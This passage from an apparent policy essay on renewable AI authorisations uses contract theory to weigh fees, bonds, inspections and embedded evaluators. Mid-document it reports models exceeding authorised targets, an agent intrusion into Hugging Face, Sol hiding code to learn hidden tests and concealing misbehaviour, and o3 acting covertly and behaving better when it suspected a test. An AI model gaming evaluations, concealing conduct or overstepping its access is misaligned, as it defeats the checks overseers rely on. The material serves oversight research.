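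A frontier developer also has reason to stop because it can retrain a flagged model and submit the new version instead. Lowering the threshold for the old version would do little to change that choice, and might even encourage the developer to leave the fault in place. The theoretical models here assume that the product stays the same and that the developer's private information was fixed at the start, so they don't cover cases where either changes between renewals.

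McClellan also assumes that everyone sees the test results. He thinks this is reasonable for drugs, because a regulator can make companies register their trials in advance and can verify the outcomes. An AI regulator would need the same powers. Without them, its problem would be closer to the one in Escobar and Zhang's *Delegating learning* (2021), where only the agent sees the results and the principal has to rely on the agent's reports.

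The falling threshold is harder to accept when the potential harm is catastrophic. If a dangerous model would do ten times as much damage as in the running case, releasing models after the large round alone would lose an average of 9.6 before testing costs. Requiring the evaluation as well would bring a gain of 2.6, which is less than the 4.7 the tests would cost. In this case the regulator should let the developer quit, since society would lose only the benefits of a model that was probably dangerous.

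McClellan's basic rule allows for this, because it never lowers the threshold below break-even, which would now be at a 1% probability of danger. But this protects the regulator only if its estimates are right, and lowering the threshold after bad evidence removes the margin for error on the models that most need it. In the original running case, a regulator that had lowered its threshold might release a model with one flag and then two clean results. If 30% of submitted models were dangerous, instead of 10%, this model's probability of danger would be 14.5%, and releasing it would lose 5.9 a quarter. A regulator that kept its threshold at a score of 20 would still be waiting for two more clean results.

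Staging allows a less risky concession. McClellan, like Henry and Ottaviani, treats approval as final, but a regulator that can withdraw a model could lower the threshold for a small partner stage and keep it fixed for general release. In the running case, a mistake at the partner stage does a tenth as much harm. The regulator would still have to limit what the developer earns from partners, for the reasons in the previous section. It should not lower the threshold for publishing the weights.

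Fast tracks sort developers by what they believe, so, like an application fee, they do not stop a developer that sincerely but wrongly thinks its model is safe. That developer will choose the fast track, and if its model passes one evaluation, the regulator will authorise release on half the usual evidence. A regulator could reduce this risk by offering the fast track only for early stages, or only to developers whose past predictions about their models were accurate.

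The regulator could also address the original problem by making developers finish their tests. McClellan shows that if a developer can refuse to take part at the start but cannot quit later, fixed thresholds are best again. An authorisation for internal use could therefore require the developer to complete an agreed set of tests, even if it no longer wanted to release the model. The requirement has to be attached to something the developer already values, because in the example of 1,000 models, a developer that could decline to apply would never agree to both rounds.

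The government could solve that too by paying for the second evaluation, at an average cost of 0.66 for each of the 1,000 models. A developer would then expect to spend 4 and earn 4.3, so it would start. The regulator could keep the stricter requirement, and the number of dangerous models released would fall from 4 to 0.8.

But using public money to pay for all the tests could be a mistake. McClellan finds that higher testing costs always hurt the regulator when the developer has no private information, but can help when it does, because they discourage developers that know their products are likely to fail. The developer should therefore pay for the first round, when its willingness to spend is evidence of what it knows. Public funding is better kept for follow-up tests after a doubtful result, when the developer might otherwise give up.

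## Check that the evidence has not been shaped to win renewal

When renewal depends on a test result, the developer has a reason to improve the result whether or not the model itself improves. With quarterly renewal, a developer could lose the next quarter's sales because of a poor score in March, which would have no such effect under a year-long permission. A developer might tighten its filters only for the two weeks around the review, or postpone an experiment that it expects to go badly.

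Venture capitalists face the same problem with young companies, because they often provide money in rounds and decide before each one whether to continue.

### Window dressing between funding rounds

*Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities* (Cornelli and Yosha, 2003) models an investor who pays for a project in stages and can abandon it after seeing early results. The entrepreneur wants the project to continue and can make those results look better without improving the project, which the paper calls window dressing. According to an earlier version, *Stage financing and the role of convertible debt* (1997), the entrepreneur will always do this if the investor holds plain debt and shares.

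Their remedy is a convertible security, such as a loan that the investor may exchange for a large share of the company. The investor converts when the results look good. Window dressing therefore makes the project more likely to survive, but also makes the entrepreneur more likely to lose a large share of the company.

Suppose a founder's stake is worth 10 if the investor continues without converting, 4 if the investor converts and nothing if the investor pulls out. The founder could use a trick to make the results look one grade better. This has a 30% chance of saving the project, which gains the founder 10, and a 60% chance of triggering conversion, which costs the founder 6. The average loss of 3.6 exceeds the average gain of 3, so the founder leaves the results alone.

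The same kind of contract can help when the entrepreneur chooses which experiments to run, rather than inflating their results. *Persuasion in Relationship Finance* (Azarmsa and Cong, 2019) finds that the entrepreneur will produce good information after promising early investors convertible securities at a fixed price and quantity.

But the remedy can fail when success depends on how hard the founder works. Laux (2026), in *Financing Constraints, Performance Manipulation, and Founder Replacement*, points out that taking shares away after good results also weakens the founder's reason to earn good results honestly. Laux's alternative is to pay founders who lose their jobs. In his model, the probability m that an unsuitable founder gets a good result through window dressing is

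m = (1 − a)(B − Y)/k

where a is the probability that the founder turns out to be suitable, B is the value to the founder of staying in charge, Y is the exit payment and k measures how costly window dressing is. If Y equals B, the founder has nothing to gain from it. Many founders cannot offer investors a contract with such a large exit payment, because too little would be left to repay the investment. In Laux's numerical example, B is 2, the founder can afford a Y of only 1.39, and about 15% of unsuitable founders keep their jobs through window dressing.

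Laux also finds that window dressing increases when results are hard for outsiders to evaluate, and gives AI as an example. Window dressing also increases when the next round requires more money, so the investor has the worst information when making the largest decisions.

More frequent review can either increase or reduce manipulation. Yung (2019), in *Entrepreneurial manipulation with staged financing*, finds this for staged finance compared with a single round. In the running case, suppose a trick raises a dangerous model's chance of passing from 20% to 60%, and a year of release is worth 30 to the developer. If one review decides the whole year, the trick is worth 12. If a separate review decides each quarter, and one failure ends the permission, the trick is worth less than 4 at each review. A developer that had to pay 4 for each use would therefore use the trick on the annual review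 but not on the quarterly ones. If a single payment of 4 made the trick work at all four quarterly reviews, it would be worth 7.9 in total, so the developer would pay.

Training a model towards a known test is a trick with this kind of lasting effect. The working paper *Manipulation and Fraud with Staged Financing* finds that anti-fraud measures are more effective when regulators aim them at the first financing round. An AI regulator should likewise check most thoroughly before the first renewal, when the developer has not yet built later results on a misleading one.

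### A bond in place of a convertible security

A regulator could make it financially riskier for developers to distort their results by requiring a larger bond at each new stage. A developer would lose its bond if investigators later found that the model was dangerous and the evidence misleading.

Suppose nine months of full release are worth 22.5 to the developer, and investigators have a 30% chance of discovering a dangerous model in that time. A bond of more than 75 would then make the deception unprofitable. That is two and a half years of income from the model, which many developers could not afford to set aside. But a developer with a safe model gets the bond back, so the bond does not reduce the incentive to build one.

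The regulator could also make failure less costly, as an exit payment does, by letting the developer keep selling its previous model or promising to retest a repaired version quickly. If a developer that failed still earned 10 of the 22.5, a trick that raised its chance of passing by 40 percentage points would be worth 5 instead of 9. The concession should be modest because it can also reward a lack of effort, as Laux notes of exit payments.

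These two measures, like an application fee, do not deter a developer that believes its own results, so the regulator also needs to know how an evaluation can miss a problem.

### How a clean result can mislead

A developer can train the model on tasks like those in the test, choose a test too weak to reveal problems, or report only its best runs. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra may be better behaved, but OpenAI wrote the test, trained the model and published the result, so a regulator would want to know how many attempts OpenAI made and whether Astra had practised on similar tasks.

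The model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research worked with OpenAI to train its o3 model not to act covertly, for example by lying or deliberately underperforming. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the model's written reasoning often showed that it suspected a test. It acted covertly less often when the researchers made it more aware of being tested, and more often when they made it less aware, so they could not rule out that awareness explained part of the improvement.

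Very good behaviour is hard to interpret. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol had some openly undesirable tendencies, including cheating and concealing its misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured because OpenAI had found and reported them. If a later model showed far fewer, METR could become more worried, because the model might have learned to avoid detection.

A test can also be faulty, or its answers can leak into the training data. OpenAI audited 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, and announced the results in February 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of the audited problems had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

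These faults affect a safety regulator in different ways. A leak makes a model look more capable than it is, which could make the regulator too cautious. But if the test measures whether a model refuses dangerous requests, a leak lets the developer train the model to refuse exactly those requests. A faulty check that rejects correct answers makes a model look less capable than it is. OpenAI found such faults in at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. A model able to solve 60% of such a set would score about 50%, and could fall below a danger threshold of 55%.

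Models can also find the answers during a test. METR saw Sol hide code in a draft submission to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. In another task, Sol extracted source code that described the expected answer.

This cheating made it very hard for METR to measure Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that Sol completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40) when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours (13 to 11,400) when it discarded them, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. If a regulator had set a limit of 40 hours for unsupervised use, Sol would have passed under the first scoring rule and failed under the other two. The regulator should therefore decide how to score cheating before the test. Counting it as a failure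 may be the wrong choice in a test of hacking ability, because a model that breaks into the scoring system has shown that ability.

The 270-hour figure is also far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. A test stops distinguishing between models once they solve nearly everything in it. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tried to measure how long a task Astra could do without writing out its reasoning, but could only narrow the answer to between 8 minutes and an hour, partly because Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks. The researchers had earlier predicted, using data up to April 2026, that models would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Before each term, a regulator should check that its tests are still hard enough for the models it expects.

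### What a weaker test costs

In the running case, if a dangerous model recognised half of its tests and behaved well in those, the chance of a flag would fall from 80% to 40%. As in the earlier examples, this would cut the value of the limited-release plan from 18.2 to 6.2 and let 36% of dangerous models pass two tests in a row.

If the regulator knew about the problem, each clean result would multiply the score by 1.5 instead of 4.5, so reaching a score of 20 would take eight clean results instead of two. At one evaluation a quarter, that would take two years, and only 43% of safe models would get eight clean results in a row.

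If the regulator did not know this, it would think a model with one clean result had a 2.4% probability of being dangerous, when the correct figure was 6.9%. Releasing the model would still be worthwhile in the running case, because 6.9% is below the break-even probability. But if a dangerous model did harm of 150 a quarter instead of 100, the regulator would expect to gain 5.1 in each later quarter but would lose 0.9 on average.

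The regulator can also use these figures to decide how much to spend on checking. A check that restored the detection rate to 80% would be worth 12 for a model whose developer had trained it towards the test. If one developer in ten did this, checking every model would be worth 1.2 per model, or about an eighth of the benefit of giving a safe model a quarter of full release.

### What each remedy can detect

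The table compares five remedies. None of them helps when a test is too easy, which only harder tasks can fix.

| Remedy | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-back test questions | Training on the published questions | A model that recognises tests, and faults in the hidden questions |
| Outside evaluators who choose the tests | Weak tests and selective reporting | How the developer trained the model and how it behaves inside the company |
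| Embedded evaluators | Training towards the test, failed runs and misbehaviour in internal use | Whatever the company does not show them |
| Access to model internals | Signs that the model has recognised a test or is hiding an ability | Selective reporting by the developer |
| Whistleblower channels | Deliberate concealment by the company | Problems that no employee has noticed |

Testing a model on held-back questions takes little effort, and the results are easy to interpret. Suppose a model refuses 98% of 400 published dangerous requests but only 85% of 400 similar hidden ones. Chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about four points, so the developer has probably trained the model towards the published set. But a developer that hosts the model can record the hidden questions as they arrive, so the evaluators need new ones for each renewal.

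Hidden questions can also measure the wrong thing. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated six AI companies competing for customers over 40 monthly rounds, with 13 benchmarks. Keeping the benchmarks private narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most of them but widened it on a few, where the hidden questions gave a different weight to each ability. The simulation can suggest hypotheses, but it does not show how real companies would respond.

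Evaluators who choose the tests can also choose when to run them. If a developer tightened its filters for two weeks of a 13-week term, a test on a random day would have an 85% chance of running under the ordinary settings.

Evaluators need to see a model's reasoning or its internal activity to find out whether it is behaving well only because it recognises a test. OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's raw reasoning and to a second version of the model, which METR calls "railfree". METR praised OpenAI for not training the model on how its reasoning looked, since such training could teach it to conceal its intentions. A regulator could make avoiding this training a condition of authorisation, because otherwise the reasoning would become less useful as evidence at each renewal.

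Evaluators cannot check some claims by testing the finished model. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to support: training did not reward the model for subverting its developers, strong tests found no tendency to do so, the model never attempted it during internal use, and the developer would detect reasoning about it. An outsider with access to the finished model can examine the second claim. To check the others, evaluators need training records, logs of internal use and knowledge of how the company monitors its models.

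### Embedded evaluators since September

Embedded evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to admit them, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would too. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in the idea because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

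By mid-October, Anthropic had begun giving a METR team this access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, and names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as further evaluators. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements provide less access than Altman promised.

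Evaluators' access is of limited use to the public if the company controls what they can publish. METR's June evaluation of Sol took place under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR said OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

The same dispute arose again in the autumn. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people with knowledge of the talks, who said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions. It reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, and that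 evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

A regulator could avoid much of this dispute by receiving the full report in confidence while the public gets the redacted one. It should also require evaluators to list what they asked for and did not get, since a report that finds no problems is weaker evidence if the evaluators have not seen the training logs. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that evaluators need enough resources and that their findings must influence the company's decisions.

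Employees can tell evaluators where to look if they feel safe doing so. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, staff cannot be expected to help evaluators if they don't know what they may say. The authorisation should therefore name the people whom any employee may contact about safety evidence, and forbid the company to punish employees for contacting them.

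### Who pays the evaluator

A developer with a dangerous model will prefer a lenient evaluator if it can choose. In the running case, choosing an evaluator that catches 40% of dangerous models over one that catches 80% helps the developer as much as the trick described earlier. Even an honest evaluator will attract more customers if its methods are weaker.

Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and the two companies already run a joint business group. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's business, but it could still lose that business. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial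 business with the companies they assess.

Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding. These nonprofits would still depend on the company, because it could end their access, and they could do only the work their donors would support.

The regulator could instead charge the developer a fee, choose the evaluator and pay it the same amount whatever the result. The developer would still pay for the first round of tests. California's SB 53 already follows part of this approach. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law leaves companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies have powers to verify their claims. It adds that California will need to strengthen its supply of evaluators.

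One proposal to protect trade secrets would make the shortage worse. According to Reuters, the talks covered barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If the ban applied to whole organisations, each evaluation organisation would depend on a single company for access, and perhaps for income. Applying it only to individual staff would protect most of the secrets and still let the organisation compare developers.

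## Choose how long each authorisation lasts and what to promise in advance

Even honestly reported evidence goes out of date, because developers keep changing their models, safeguards and tools. The regulator must decide how long to rely on a result before asking for a new one. Short terms keep the evidence current, but a developer that has to return every quarter needs to know how the regulator will treat it each time.

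### How quickly a clean result goes out of date

The running case has assumed that a safe model stays safe. Suppose instead that each quarter a safe model has a 5% chance of becoming dangerous, through an update or a new tool, and that a dangerous model never becomes safe. If p<sub>0</sub> is the probability of danger just after an evaluation and h is the quarterly chance of a change for the worse, the probability after t quarters is

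p<sub>t</sub> = 1 − (1 − p<sub>0</sub>)(1 − h)<sup>t</sup>

After a clean result, the probability is 2.4%, rising to 7.3% after one quarter and 11.9% after two. A cautious regulator can assume that each quarter's change happens on the first day. Another quarter of full release is then worth 2.0, but a second would lose 3.1, because 11.9% is above the break-even probability of 9.1%. A clean result therefore supports only one more quarter of full release.

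If changes are equally likely at any time in the quarter, the probability reaches break-even after about 18 weeks. The table gives this limit for other rates of change and for stronger evidence.

| Chance per quarter that a safe model becomes dangerous | After one clean result | After two clean results | If the model was certainly safe when tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21 months | 27 months | 28 months |
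| 2% | 11 months | 13 months | 14 months |
| 5% | 4 months | 5 months | 6 months |
| 10% | 2 months | 3 months | 3 months |

Better testing can extend an authorisation by surprisingly little. At a 5% rate of change, even a perfect evaluation would support less than six months of use. A developer that wants a longer term should change its model less often, or have its changes checked as it makes them.

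Suppose the developer changes nothing before the first evaluation. The plan of one limited quarter followed by nine months of full release, which was worth 18.2 when safe models stayed safe, would lose 7.7. With a new evaluation before each quarter, it would be worth 5.2 before the cost of the extra tests. This assumes that each test has a fresh chance of catching a dangerous model. If a dangerous model that passed once would pass every later test too, the plan would be worth only 1.0, and the last quarter would lose money.

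The regulator will have to guess the 5% at first. If it had followed 20 safe models for a quarter and one had become dangerous, the 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from about 0.1% to 25%. It therefore makes sense to start with short terms and lengthen them as the record grows.

### End the term early when something changes

A fixed term lasts as long for a model that received a major update on its second day as for one that never changed. To avoid this, the regulator can end the term early when a listed event occurs, such as a new version, a large increase in the computing power the model may use for each task, or a serious incident.

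Suppose the developer's deliberate changes account for four of the five percentage points of quarterly risk in the running case. If the regulator reviews each of these changes before it takes effect, only a 1% risk per quarter remains, and a clean result can support a term of up to 21 months. If the developer fails to report half of them, the remaining risk is about 3% per quarter and the limit falls to seven months. Terms that end when specified events occur therefore still need a fixed expiry date, based on how many changes the regulator expects to miss.

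The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers sign voluntarily to help show that they comply with the AI Act, requires updated reports both after certain events and at regular intervals. Signatories must update their report on a model when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for accepting its risks has been materially undermined. Examples include further training, new tools, a change in how people use the model, serious incidents and developments that cast doubt on the earlier evaluations. If the developer plans the change itself, it must finish the new assessment before putting the changed model on the market. For its most capable models, it must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model has not changed.

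In the running case, a six-month interval would suit a model whose chance of becoming dangerous was below about 3.5% a quarter. But updating a report is a weaker duty than renewing an authorisation, because the developer can keep selling the model unless the authorities act.

The regulator also needs to know which evidence a change affects. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, distinguishes whether evidence is valid from whether it still applies to the system in its current setting. A test of a trading agent in calm markets may remain valid, but it does not justify letting the agent trade alone during a crash. Even though the agent has not changed, its permission should shrink, perhaps to recommending trades for a person to approve.

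Shajari proposes recording what each piece of evidence depends on, so that a change reopens only the affected evidence. A regulator of frontier models could record these dependencies in the authorisation. If the cybersecurity evaluation assumed that the model had no internet access, giving it access would reopen that evaluation but not necessarily the one on medical advice. The proposal also covers tasks already under way when a permission is narrowed. Each approved action carries the version number of the permission behind it, and the system rejects the action if that number is out of date. The software did this correctly in tests with a simulated stockbroker, but those conditions are very different from a frontier model with millions of users.

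### Announced reviews and surprise inspections

A developer that knows the date of a review can prepare for it and relax afterwards. Suppose a developer saves 1 unit for each month it neglects its monitoring, and loses 6 if an inspector finds the neglect that month. If the inspector always comes in the last month of the quarter, the developer will neglect its monitoring in the first two. If the inspector instead has a one-in-three chance of coming each month, a developer that neglects its monitoring saves 1 but loses 2 on average, so it keeps monitoring. Any chance above one in six is enough, or about one surprise inspection every six months. Announced inspections would have to be monthly to have the same effect.

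Surprise inspections also have a drawback, because an inspector who happens to return a week after a clean evaluation will learn very little. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) works out the best schedule when both incentives and information matter. In its model, the quality of a firm's product switches between high and low at random, and the firm's hidden effort makes high quality more likely. The firm's income depends on its reputation, and each inspection is expensive but reveals the product's quality to everyone.

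If the regulator mainly wants information, it should inspect at fixed intervals, long enough for uncertainty to build up and make an inspection useful. If it mainly wants the firm to make an effort, it should inspect at random, with the same chance at every moment, so that the firm can never safely relax. When both matter, the regulator should leave each firm uninspected for a fixed period after an inspection, then inspect some firms immediately and put the others into a pool for random inspection.

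Varas and colleagues point to restaurants, where hygiene inspectors usually arrive unannounced, and to aircraft, which have one type of check every 400 to 600 flight hours. As with aircraft, an AI model's authorisation could expire after a stated amount of use instead of on a date if danger builds up with use, for example because more people search for jailbreaks.

*Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball and Knoepfle, 2023) finds that periodic inspections are best when the work the inspector can't see mainly makes a success come sooner, and random inspections are best when it mainly delays a breakdown. Monitoring a model for misuse is mostly work that delays a breakdown.

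However, Varas and colleagues assume that the regulator commits to its whole schedule at the start. A regulator that expects developers to behave well will be tempted to skip expensive surprise visits, and developers may guess this. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) studies an inspector that follows a schedule only if doing so is in its own interest at every point. In that case, fixed inspection cycles maximise compliance. The inspector suspends the cycle while a firm is reporting its own non-compliance, which gives the firm a reason to admit it.

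A regulator of frontier AI can run different checks on different schedules. Full evaluations are expensive and mainly provide information, so they belong at the end of each term. An embedded evaluator can check the filter settings or a sample of the monitoring logs in an afternoon, and can do so on any day.

### When short permissions do as well as one long one

Even if the evidence supports only a quarter at a time, the regulator could promise in January how it will treat the developer for the next three years. Whether it needs to is an old question in the theory of contracts. Fudenberg, Holmström and Milgrom answered it in *Short-Term Contracts and Long-Term Agency Relationships* (1990). They prove that a series of short contracts does as well as the best long one if four conditions hold:

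1. The contract can depend on all public information.
2. The agent can borrow and save on the same terms as the principal.
3. Whenever the parties make a new contract, they have common knowledge of the technology and of each other's preferences, so neither has private information that matters for the future.
4. Among the contracts that the agent would actually carry out, the principal can always gain by accepting one that is worse for the agent, and the reverse. Economists say that the frontier of their expected payoffs slopes downwards.

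Under these conditions, neither party will later want to rewrite the best long contract, so a promise not to rewrite it adds nothing. The second condition lets the parties settle their accounts every term. If a long contract would pay the agent 105 next year for this year's work and the interest rate is 5%, a short contract can pay 100 now. The theorem still holds when the agent's effort is hidden, as long as that effort leaves the agent with no private information when the parties agree the next contract.

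Salanie and Rey (1990), in *Long-term, Short-term and Renegotiation*, prove a closely related result for short contracts that can be renegotiated. It requires that payments between the parties are not too limited, that their objectives conflict and that neither has relevant private information whenever they make a contract.

A government department that buys a model for its own staff comes closest to meeting these conditions, because it can pay the developer. A regulator of frontier AI struggles to meet any of the four.

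The first condition fails when something is visible to everyone but hard to define in an authorisation. For example, anyone can read METR's widely varying estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, but renewal can depend on them only if the authorisation specifies how to score cheating. A general impression that a developer has become careless is even harder to define.

The second condition is a problem because a regulator usually rewards a developer with permission instead of money, and the developer can't save future permission as it could save money. If it spends heavily on safety now because it expects this to make later renewals easier, the regulator can't repay it at the end of the term, so the developer has to trust the regulator to honour that expectation later.

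The third condition is the least realistic. By renewal, the developer knows about failed training runs, internal incidents and plans for the next version that the regulator has not seen. The effects of neglect can also last, so a developer that skipped some safety training in March will know in June that the model is riskier than it looks. Embedded evaluators and a duty to report incidents only narrow this gap.

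The fourth condition fails when carrying out a threat would hurt both sides. If hospitals depend on a model, switching it off because the developer handed in its evidence late may harm the public as well as the developer. Both sides would then prefer to drop the threat.

### The ratchet effect

When the third condition fails, a developer may hide good news. *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) describes a regulator that pays a firm to carry out a project in each of two periods. The firm knows how efficient it is, but the regulator sees only the final cost, which also depends on the firm's effort. If the cost is low in the first period, the regulator infers that the firm is efficient and offers it less money in the second, which is known as the ratchet effect. A footnote mentions garment workers at Levi's who hid finished stock to avoid looking too productive.

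A similar problem could arise with safeguards. Suppose a developer earns 6 per term from release, before the cost of safeguards, and the regulator can require a basic standard or a high one. Only the developer knows which row of this table describes it.

| Developer | Cost of the basic standard | Cost of the high standard |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 2 | 6 |
| Inefficient | 6 | 11 |

If there were only one term, the regulator could offer a wider release, worth an extra 4.5, to any developer that met the high standard. The efficient developer would earn 4.5 by accepting and 4 by staying with the basic standard, so it would accept. The inefficient one would lose 0.5 by accepting and break even otherwise, so it would refuse. The regulator would get better safeguards from any developer that could afford them.

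If there is a second term and the regulator makes no promises about it, a developer that meets the high standard in the first term will have to meet it again without the extra, because the regulator now knows it can. The efficient developer would therefore hide this ability and earn 4 in each term, rather than earn 4.5 in the first term and nothing in the second.

The regulator would have to raise the extra to 8 to make up for this. But the inefficient developer could then meet the high standard for one term, make a profit of 3 and leave the market before the second. Both developers would accept the offer, so it would not help the regulator tell them apart.

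The regulator could avoid the problem by promising to offer 4.5 in both terms. Laffont and Tirole note that this is the best policy for a regulator that can commit itself. Under this policy, the regulator deliberately ignores in the second term what it learned in the first.

With only two kinds of developer, a large reward can sometimes get them to reveal how efficient they are if their costs are far enough apart. Laffont and Tirole prove that when efficiency can take any value in a range, nothing the regulator offers in the first period will get every firm to reveal its own. A firm that imitates a very slightly less efficient one loses almost nothing in the first period and gains a noticeable profit in the second, so some firms will do this.

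The effect is probably weaker in frontier AI than in this example, because developers also sell to customers who care about safety. A developer with unusually good safeguards has a commercial reason to advertise them. The danger is greater for safeguards that customers never see, such as a cheap way to monitor internal use.

### Promises that become expensive to keep

Short permissions can also discourage investment. Crawford (1986), in *Long-Term Relationships Governed by Short-Term Contracts*, finds that short-term contracts tend, with exceptions, to make the parties invest too little when most of the investment cannot be recovered and the relationship helps them smooth their spending over time.

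Suppose a developer could build a monitoring system that costs 12 and would earn it an extra 5 in each of the next three quarters. If it has a 90% chance of passing each of the two renewals, it expects to earn 13.6, so it builds the system. Now suppose there is also a 15% chance at each renewal that the regulator will refuse for some reason unrelated to the evidence, such as a change of minister. The expected income falls to 11.8, so the developer does not build it. A hospital deciding whether to connect its records to the model faces the same problem.

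The opposite fear is that the regulator will never refuse. Suppose a term ends before the developer has finished its new evaluation. In the running case, another quarter of authorisation would lose 3.1 on average, so the authorisation should lapse. But if the disruption from switching the model off would lose its users 5, the regulator will probably grant an extension. A developer that foresees this has little reason to finish its evaluation on time and good reason to sign up hospitals quickly.

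Anthropic's pledge to pause development shows that a company can drop a promise when it becomes hard to keep. In 2023, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

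Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace of development, and it would be less able to do safety research on the most capable models. It also said governments had been slow to act and evaluations often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

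These may be good reasons, but Anthropic could have foreseen the problem of rivals in 2023, when the pledge required very little of it. If it had written the exception into the policy then, outsiders would have known how far they could rely on the promise. Anthropic both set the terms and was bound by them, so it could also change them without anyone else's agreement. Companies do sometimes keep such promises. OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra in August 2026 under a rule it had written for itself. But a hospital or a rival developer cannot tell beforehand which promises a company will keep.

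The same doubt can weaken a regulator that would keep its word. In *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, Hongcheng Li (2026) studies a contract in which the principal knows how tempted it will be to break the agreement and the agent does not. In equilibrium, even the most reliable principal does no better than the least reliable one the agent thinks it might be facing. Information about reliability helps only if it rules out that worst case. In one example, a government agency faces penalties for failing to pay a supplier, but harsher penalties don't help the agency if the supplier cannot see them.

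Li models a single contract, but a regulator that meets the same developers every quarter can also build a reputation. A new regulator has no record yet, so it will gain more from a published rule that it can change only through a public process than from privately resolving to be fair.

### Learn only what you can be trusted with

Some promises will remain impossible to make. *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (Doval and Skreta, 2020) shows how to design rules for a principal that can bind itself for only one period at a time. A principal with full commitment can ask the agent for its private information and promise not to use it against the agent. Without that promise, the agent will expect the principal to use whatever it learns.

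Doval and Skreta therefore treat what the principal learns as part of the design. In each period, the rules determine both a decision and the belief about the agent that the principal takes into the next period. The rules must give the agent a reason to take part and tell the truth, and they must leave the principal willing to carry out its plan later, given what it will then believe. The result also applies when the agent's private information changes over time.

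In the ratchet example, an outside evaluator could tell the regulator that a developer had met the basic standard without revealing how cheaply it had done so or how far it had exceeded the standard. The developer could then improve its safeguards without fear of a harder standard next term. The regulator would give up some chances to raise the standard, but it would not have had those chances anyway if the developer had hidden its progress.

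This is a sensible way to treat information about cost but would be a terrible way to treat information about danger. A regulator that agreed not to hear that a model had failed a weapons test would lose the main reason for having renewals.

A regulator that deals with many developers has another way to get information. *Turning the Ratchet* (Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei, 2025) models a principal that offers one-period contracts to a large number of agents and can break its promises about later periods. The principal keeps its promises because every agent would see a broken one, and those who had not yet revealed their information would then never do so.

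Suppose that each quarter one more developer reveals a cheaper way to meet a safety standard, and that this information is worth 6 to the regulator. In return, the regulator promises that developer four quarters of easier terms, each of which loses the regulator 1. At any time, four developers have easier terms, so the regulator will keep its promises, because doing so loses it 4 a quarter and brings in new information worth 6. If the information were worth only 3, the regulator would do better to break its promises, so developers would not believe them and would reveal nothing. Ekmekci and colleagues prove that, when everyone is patient enough, a comparison of this kind determines whether one-period contracts can draw out any information.

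They also find that the principal should learn the information gradually, since once it has learned everything it has nothing to lose by breaking its promises. The rewards should come soon after an agent reveals its information and then fade. The principal would like to pay the whole reward at once, but a large early payment would attract agents who pretend to be efficient and then leave, like the inefficient developer in the ratchet example.

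Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so a regulator could run out of developers with something left to reveal. But each new model brings new information, and developers have lawyers and trade associations, so they will notice if the regulator breaks a promise to one of them.

### Promise the rule, not the permission

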